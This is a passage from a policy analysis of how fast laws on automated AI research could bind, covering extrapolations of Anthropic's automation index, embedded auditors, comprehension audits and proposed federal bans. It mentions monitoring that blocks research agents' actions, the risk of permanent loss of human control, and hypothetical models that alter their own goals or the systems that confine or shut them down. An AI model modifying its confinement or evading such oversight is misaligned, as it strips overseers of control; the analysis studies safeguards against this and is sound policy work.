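This quantity is negative below 50%, zero at 50% and positive above it, with no upper or lower limit. If it rises at a constant rate, the share follows an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, is steepest at 50% and flattens out as it nears 100%.

Anthropic's index rose from about 1% to 26% in five months. In log-odds that is a rise from −4.60 to −1.05, or

3.55 ÷ 5 ≈ 0.71 per month.

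A share of 90% has log-odds of 2.20, so going from 50% to 90% at this rate takes 2.20 ÷ 0.71 ≈ 3.1 months, or 94 days. If the 1% reading is from February and the rise took six months, the rate is 0.59 and the time is 3.7 months.

Two readings of one company's self-rated index are not enough to support a forecast, because many different curves fit two points, including one that levels off at 40%. The method is also very sensitive to the low reading, which is the harder of the two to measure. The step from 50% to 90% takes 2.6 months if the true share at the start of the five months was 0.5%, and 3.9 months if that share was 2%.

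Other extrapolations from Anthropic's data are slower. Mowshowitz quotes one by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and the research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. If those two stages mean roughly 50% and 90%, Todd's extrapolation takes six months to get from one to the other, twice as long as the illustration. The illustration also reaches 50% much earlier, in mid-October 2026.

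METR's time horizons suggest an even slower pace. On METR's success curve, the log-odds of completing a task of fixed length rise by β × ln 2 each time the horizon doubles. If β is 1 and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the log-odds rise by 0.19 per month, about a quarter of the index's pace. This comparison is a reason to take the slower paces seriously, although completing a test task is different from leading a piece of research.

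Starting from a trigger of 50%, the share after a lag of L months is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−rL))

where r is the monthly rise in log-odds. The table applies this to the totals without a preparation period.

| AI-led share when the duty binds | Pace of the index (r = 0.71) | Half that pace | A quarter of that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly metric | 60–89% | 55–74% | 52–63% |
| Outside assessment | 93% to over 99% | 78–99% | 66–92% |
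| Randomized study | Over 99% | 99% or more | 91% to over 99% |
| Time from 50% to 90% | 3.1 months | 6.2 months | 12.4 months |

For the monthly metric, the overshoot is 10 to 39 points at the full pace and 2 to 13 at a quarter of it. If the statute also allowed four months to prepare, even the quickest version of the monthly design would not bind until 96% at the full pace and 69% at the slowest.

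### When a trigger works in time

A trigger works in time if the recognition lag is shorter than the time automation takes to get from the trigger to the level the law is meant to forestall. With a constant rise in log-odds, the condition is

L < (log-odds of that level − log-odds of the trigger) ÷ r.

For a trigger of 50% and a level of 90%, the right-hand side is 2.20 ÷ r. At its slowest, the second design takes 414 days and satisfies the condition only if the rise from 50% to 90% takes more than 13.6 months, over four times as long as in the illustration. For the third design at its slowest, the rise would have to take almost five years.

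The 90% level is only an example, and a legislature might care about something else.

The 90% figure suits a law meant to put auditors in place while people still lead a fair part of the work. If the law is meant to prevent research with no human involvement, the relevant figure is the share that AI does with full autonomy, which was zero in August. The log-odds of zero are undefined, so the index gives no trend for that level. The time available could be short or many years. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, which is less than the third design's minimum total delay.

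A legal duty that takes effect late can still be useful. Auditors who arrive when AI research is 95% automated can still read the logs and stop bad practices. The delay is most harmful when something irreversible can happen before the duty applies, such as the permanent loss of human control that GovAI lists among the risks of an intelligence explosion.

### Duties that already apply

During the lag, a developer must still follow the laws already enacted. If it reports to California every quarter, at least one summary of its internal risk assessments would normally be due during the 94 days between 50% and 90% in the illustration.

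How much this helps depends on what the new duty would add. If it only required a safety framework, the lag would do no harm, because the large developers already have one. GovAI's proposals go further, with embedded auditors and reports on the extent of automation, the pace of progress, the division of research spending and the use of AI in high-stakes decisions. Current laws do not require these. A Californian official could read in a quarterly summary that a company considers its risks low, and not learn that AI's share of the company's research had risen from half to nine tenths since the previous summary.

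### Automation without faster progress

The calculation assumes that a high AI share is worth preventing. In September, responding to Anthropic's chart, computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that automating tasks does not automate the whole process, and that even an automated process need not bring faster progress. Software engineering is the main precedent. A year earlier, many people expected output to rise sharply once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, but Narayanan says they ship only moderately faster and the benefit to users is unclear. He expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, while people keep the essential work between tasks, which is hard to formalize.

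Anthropic's experience partly supports this. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck for agents' output. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write, so staff have started building tools to monitor the agents.

METR, by contrast, found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, probably mostly because of AI. The public evidence doesn't settle the matter, because it concerns well-specified tasks, where Narayanan would also expect AI to do best. But it counts against the view that automation has made no difference to progress so far.

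The pace doubled over a year in which Claude led almost none of the research until the spring and only 26% by August. A trigger set at half of the work could therefore come after the acceleration that worries legislators.

Experts also disagree on how much faster researchers must work before overall progress doubles. Around the release of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that this would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as about a 40-fold speed-up of labour, but its own guess is about fivefold. Cotra's figure is about tenfold. If Anthropic was right, a high AI share could coexist with modest acceleration for some time, and a late duty would do less harm than the overshoot figures suggest.

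### Precautions that companies take anyway

Developers can also act before a law makes them. According to *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (吕, 2026), Anthropic's monitoring checks every action by its research agents before it happens. The agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and the system blocked about 0.002%, or some 20,000. Anthropic also wants its planned outside evaluators to verify safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. In a post that Narayanan quotes, OpenAI writes that the industry should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely.

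Voluntary measures can start without anyone having to prove that a threshold has been crossed. If every leading developer adopted them well before the trigger, the lag would matter much less.

Anthropic's precautions depend, however, on its own estimate of how close it is to doubling the pace of progress, so they can be late by as much as that estimate is wrong. In the spring, the company thought such a doubling would require ten times the uplift it observed. By early November, it was telling investors that it might imminently meet its threshold for this.

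Outside evaluators who work by invitation can have conflicts of interest, and the company that invites them can limit what they examine. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Anthropic says that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in a sample week in July, but Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power.

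Competition limits how much one company will slow down alone. Anthropic expects its automation figures to change if developers coordinate to slow down, which suggests that it does not expect to slow down much without that coordination.

### Emergency orders

If a developer's research were running out of control, a government with the right powers could presumably act within two days, as Italy did against DeepSeek. The lag would then exclude the official review and the preparation period.

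A two-day order would not remove the time officials take to find out. Under the monthly design, the total delay would be 19 to 92 days, almost the same as with the self-executing duty. Without regular reports, it could be much longer. The latest public reading of Anthropic's index, 26%, was 95 days old on 4 December if it described the end of August. Continuing the illustration from that reading, the share on 4 December would be 76% at the full pace, 52% at half that pace and 38% at a quarter. An official with only the public figure could not tell whether the company had passed 50%.

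Emergencies also tend to start with a visible event, such as the breach of Hugging Face. The AI share may rise to the level the law is meant to prevent without any such event, and an official who acted by extrapolating from two readings would have a weak case in court. An emergency power works best against a danger officials can already see, so it makes up for a slow review much better than for a missing measurement.

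## Proposals to make duties start sooner

Proposals exist to shorten most stages of the recognition lag. Officials could learn of automation sooner, act on a lower threshold, or impose duties before they finish their review. Two planned federal bans would stop certain work until an agency allows it, so official delay would hold up the developer's work rather than the start of its duties.

### Auditors and regular reports

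GovAI's September paper recommends auditors inside frontier companies and regular reports on key indicators of automation. Alan Chan and Christoph Winter wrote it with many co-authors, including senior people at two of the companies that would host the auditors, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

In the imagined case, the authority gets its first figure 69 days after the developer reaches half. An auditor who read the task records every week might need only seven days. That would cut the total from 339 days to 277, because the review, the lawsuit and the preparation would still take 270. If the auditor's notes also let officials finish their review in 30 days instead of 90, the total would be 217 days.

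Anthropic has begun giving a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI has made a similar commitment, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, an October 2026 paper by Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield. Anthropic also wants governments to require such access. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* on 4 December that the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Baird (2026) argues in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* that the government should require embedded reviewers right away.

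A requirement that takes effect on a set date doesn't depend on measuring how much AI research is automated, so it has no recognition lag. A legislature could require auditors from the start and keep the automation trigger for stricter duties. The auditors would then already be in place to notice when a developer met the trigger.

How well audits work depends largely on who chooses the auditors and who hears from them first. Bodkin and colleagues warn that outside auditors may go easy on a company that pays them or whose voluntary cooperation they need, and that few organisations have the technical skill to do the work. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, so permanent teams of that size at four companies would need about ten. That is a small number for a government, but it would have to compete with AI companies to hire them.

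Auditors also make secrets harder to keep, because each one is another person an attacker could target. GovAI recommends that automated research take place in secure environments, such as networks with no outside connection, and auditors would have to work inside them. Written reports expose less information, but the company itself writes them.

### Lower triggers and false alarms

A legislature could leave the procedure alone and lower the trigger, so that the duty arrives by the time automation reaches the level that matters. Suppose that level is 50%, the log-odds of the AI-led share rise by r a month, and the process takes L months. The duty then binds on time if

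trigger = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(rL)).

The design with outside assessment and agency review takes 110 days at its fastest and 414 at its slowest. If it took 110 days, its trigger would have to be 7% at the pace of Anthropic's index, while 34% would be low enough at a quarter of that pace. If it took 414 days, the trigger at the full pace would have to be below 0.01%, too low for anyone to measure.

Low triggers also catch developers whose automation later stalls. Imagine an industry of ten developers. Four go on to automate half of their research, and the other six level off at 8%, 15%, 25%, 33%, 38% and 45%. If a duty on any of those six counts as a false alarm, the trade-off at the pace of Anthropic's index looks like this:

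| Trigger | Days gained before the share reaches half | Developers with the duty | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 40% | 17 | 5 | 1 |
| 30% | 36 | 7 | 3 |
| 10% | 94 | 9 | 5 |
| 7% | 111 | 10 | 6 |

Measurement errors would add more false alarms. How much a false alarm matters depends on the duty it triggers. Needlessly making six companies keep better records costs little, but stopping their research could cost them billions. A statute could therefore require records at 10%, auditors at 30% and limits on experiments at 50%.

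A leading indicator, such as a test score or a company's own forecast, can also give earlier warning. It produces false alarms too, because a company may not use a capability that a test has found, and forecasts can be wrong. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers in which 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Researchers in the survey doubted that anyone could draw an effective red line for it. One argued that the more concrete the line is, the less it relates to the danger of an intelligence explosion.

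### Duties that bind during the review

A self-executing duty eliminates the part of the lag caused by official review. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate, would create such a duty. Anyone deploying a system trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to meet the bill's obligations, which cover information on the system's training and architecture. The penalty for violations would be at least $1 million a day.

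Such a fine is reasonable when the developer can count the operations. It would be harsh if the trigger were the share of work led by AI, and the developer's staff disagreed about that share. At that rate, the imagined developer would owe $69 million by the day it filed its first report. A legislature could excuse companies that had measured in good faith, but a generous excuse would weaken the incentive to measure promptly.

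A provisional duty binds while officials review the evidence and lapses if they decide that it should not apply. In the imagined case, it could start on 30 April, when the report arrives, instead of the following January. The 90-day review would no longer delay it, and neither would the lawsuit, unless a court suspended the provisional duty as well.

American drug law has a similar provision that lets the Attorney General put a new substance under temporary control 30 days after giving notice, for up to two years, while officials decide whether to control it permanently. The statute bars direct court review of the temporary order. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement and noted that a defendant could still challenge the order in a criminal trial.

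Provisional action is slower if officials first have to make a separate finding. EU competition law allows interim measures, but the European Commission must show an apparent violation and a risk of serious and irreparable harm. In its 2019 case against the chipmaker Broadcom, the Commission issued an interim order 112 days after opening proceedings, compared with the 64 days it needed to designate ByteDance. A provisional duty on AI developers would save more time if the company's own report triggered it.

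If duties start before officials finish their review, some companies will have duties they should never have had. For example, if each review took 90 days and officials eventually cleared one company in ten, nine companies would start their duties 90 days sooner for every one that spent 90 days under a duty by mistake.

Provisional duties are easier to justify when a company can later drop them without lasting harm, as with keeping logs or announcing large experiments in advance. GovAI recommends that policymakers build the option to shut down high-stakes experiments, and preparing that option would do little damage if the review cleared the company. Provisional duties that expose trade secrets to outsiders are harder to justify.

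### Testing whether people understand the work

In a comprehension audit, auditors would check whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it, and the work would stop if they did not. Auditors would not need to determine how much research AI does.

Under the plan by Bodkin and colleagues, auditors choose a contribution, such as a new training method or a finished set of experiments, and call in the people responsible at short notice. The meeting is like the oral defence of a thesis and might last up to 90 minutes. Staff explain the design, the decisions behind it and the results without using AI to answer. For each important aspect, at least one of them must be able to answer questions. They do not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does if nobody in the field could.

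After a failure, the company must pause development of the contribution and release nothing that depends on it, even internally, until the staff can show they understand it. The team gains nothing by stalling or contesting the result, because the contribution is on hold until an overdue meeting takes place, and the restrictions stay in force during an appeal.

No official has to designate the company, so the remaining delay is mostly the time until an audit finds a problem. If a fraction f of contributions would fail, the number of random audits needed to find at least one failure with probability d is

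n = ln(1 − d) ÷ ln(1 − f),

rounded up. When a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance. When only 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits, and 17 give 58%. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that auditors also use warning signs, such as a drop in human review, to choose what to examine.

They looked for such a drop in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per line of code as in early 2024 for changes with signs of AI use, and 46% as many for other changes. This suggests that reviewers pay less attention, though a reviewer can understand code without commenting on it. There is also anecdotal evidence from OpenAI, where researcher Daniel Selsam wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

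No company has tried comprehension audits, and Bodkin and colleagues call their grading rules immature. Their proposed pilot would not commit a company to any restrictions. Even in the full version, the company's own leaders would enforce the pause and the auditors would only observe, so a legislature would have to give the results legal force. Staff could also learn enough to pass while AI did nearly all the work. The audits would therefore limit how far research could get ahead of human understanding, but not how fast it could proceed.

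### Bans until an agency approves

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans to introduce the Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban AI models that recursively improve themselves. It would also ban models that, without a person's involvement, alter their own basic goals or the systems that confine them or shut them down. Both bans would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency gave its approval. The agency would license the training and deployment of models, and independent auditors inside every frontier company would report directly to it. Employees who disabled safeguards or logging would face criminal penalties. *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026) describes the summary Khanna gave to CNBC. As of 29 September, the bill was still a plan with no public text.

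Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have published their proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They announced it on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) and unveiled it on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on other advanced systems, defined as those trained with at least 10^25 operations. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the pause would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

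Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* sets a maximum of 20 years in prison for people who violate the pause or the ban. Companies could face what the sponsors call a corporate death penalty.

Once such a law is in force, slow officials delay the developer, possibly for years. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in July 2010, and it lacked some of its powers until it got a director more than five months after that. If the new AI department took a year to open and then wrote its rules as slowly as the SEC wrote its climate rule, the pause would last almost three years.

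A developer that benefits from delay under an ordinary trigger would want to answer questions quickly under a ban. But opponents of AI could prolong the ban by blocking the department's budget or appointments, and a government that wanted to end it early could fill the posts and issue weak rules.

A ban removes the recognition lag only if officials can easily tell what it covers. Sanders and Casar's pause uses training compute, which a developer can calculate in advance. But experts already expect tens of models to pass 10^25 operations, so the pause would affect many companies besides the leaders. Khanna's ban targets automated research more directly, but it would need a definition of recursive self-improvement. If the term means research with no human involved, the ban might stop nothing at present, because Anthropic's index put the share of such research at zero in August. Yet Anthropic's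 chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that recursive self-improvement is starting to happen at the company, and a definition broad enough to fit his use of the term could stop much of its research. Officials would have to settle such disputes before they could enforce the ban.

The definition of superintelligence has a similar problem. According to the sponsors' summary, it includes systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, a description that a prosecutor might apply to some current models. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign to watch for. In research automation, the bill's ban might already cover agents that rewrite their own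 tools.

A court could also undo the reversal by blocking the ban while a company challenged it. Research would then go on as before, and official delay would again benefit the developer. The threat of prison makes unclear definitions more vulnerable to challenge, because American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to know what they forbid.

Some critics, including people in the technology industry, object to a domestic pause without an international agreement because developers in other countries could continue. Casar replied that no other industry sets its rules through voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. Both bills call for international agreements, but neither makes its domestic restrictions depend on one.

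Neither ban seems close to becoming law. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the Sanders and Casar bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. By 4 December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious federal bills on frontier AI, and neither ban was among them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require official approval before a company released an advanced model. A licence required only for release would not cover models that a company used only for its own research.

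IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes a draft bill under which private organisations would audit models after training and, as is usual, no federal agency could veto them. Developers would not have to wait for approval, but an auditor's warning would come after the model existed and perhaps after staff had started using it.

A waiting period would be a milder way to delay the developer. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2026 proposal by Lifland and others for a compulsory delay before a company uses a new model for AI research. In the earlier example, a 30-day wait would move the date staff start using the model from 2 March to 1 April, so a two-week outside test that began on 2 March would finish first. Companies might avoid the wait by calling a new model an update, so the rule would need to define "new".

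GovAI also suggests a speed limit on the growth of capabilities. Enforcing one would bring back much of the lag, because it takes so long to establish that the pace has changed. A cap on the computing power used for capabilities research, which Lifland and others also proposed, would be easier to check.

### A faster route through Congress

All these designs need a law before they can take effect. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* calls for a temporary committee of both chambers to address the danger of automated AI research, a threat it describes as urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. A joint committee could save time because a bill would not have to go through every House and Senate committee that claims authority over AI.

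Congress tried a special procedure in August 2011, when it created a joint select committee on the budget deficit and promised the committee's bill a quick vote without amendments. The committee had less than four months, and after 111 days its leaders announced that the members could not agree. Such a procedure can therefore speed up a vote, but it does not produce agreement. President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI, so an AI bill might also need enough support to override a veto.

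Baird prefers a bipartisan commission that includes people from outside government, and cites the 9/11 Commission as a precedent. That commission reported 603 days after its creation, and the main law based on its work followed 148 days later. At the same pace, an AI commission set up at the start of 2027 would lead to a law in early 2029. Baird does not want every measure to wait for the commission, so the embedded reviewers would come first.

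### The case for waiting

Duties that start early may turn out to be the wrong ones. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated research, but says it is less clear how much this will speed up AI or what risks it will bring. It still favours some preparation now, partly because of the risks themselves and partly because a public backlash could otherwise lead to poorly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

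Mistakes in regulation can be expensive. LawAI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* cites an estimate that initial compliance with California's consumer privacy law cost about $55 billion, and a study which found that the EU's data protection law led about a third of the apps on Google's app store to leave. These laws covered far more companies than a law on frontier developers would, so the totals do not apply to such a law. The EU example is a better warning, because small developers find it harder to pay for lawyers and evaluations.

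The LawAI paper proposes "automatability triggers", which would make some rules start later, once AI can do most of the work of complying with them. In its sample text, a ban on unauthorised exports of models that could help people make pathogens would take effect a month after the Secretary of Commerce decided that an automated tool could identify the models covered. The tool would have to wrongly flag no more than 1% of the models outside the law and miss no more than 1% of those within it. All the companies concerned would also have to be able to buy it for at most $10,000 per test.

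Even a tool that accurate could produce many false alarms. If 10 models in 1,000 were covered, it would correctly flag about 10 and wrongly flag about 10 others, so about half of its warnings would be wrong. The sample text provides for a summary that people can check, and checking it would take time.

An automatability trigger lengthens the lag by requiring an official decision before the rules take effect, and the paper concedes that the rules may come too late if dangerous capabilities arrive before the tools for compliance. For reports on research automation, the wait might be short, because a developer whose AI leads half of its research can probably also use AI to compile the figures. But Claude's grades for Anthropic's index matched an employee's only 59% of the time, so an official who insisted on error rates of 1% might wait for years.

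The idea does not suit every duty. The LawAI paper notes that automation cannot shorten a fixed waiting period, and some compliance tasks inherently need people. A comprehension audit is one such task because it tests what staff understand without AI. These audits would never begin if a legislature delayed them until AI could do most of the work.
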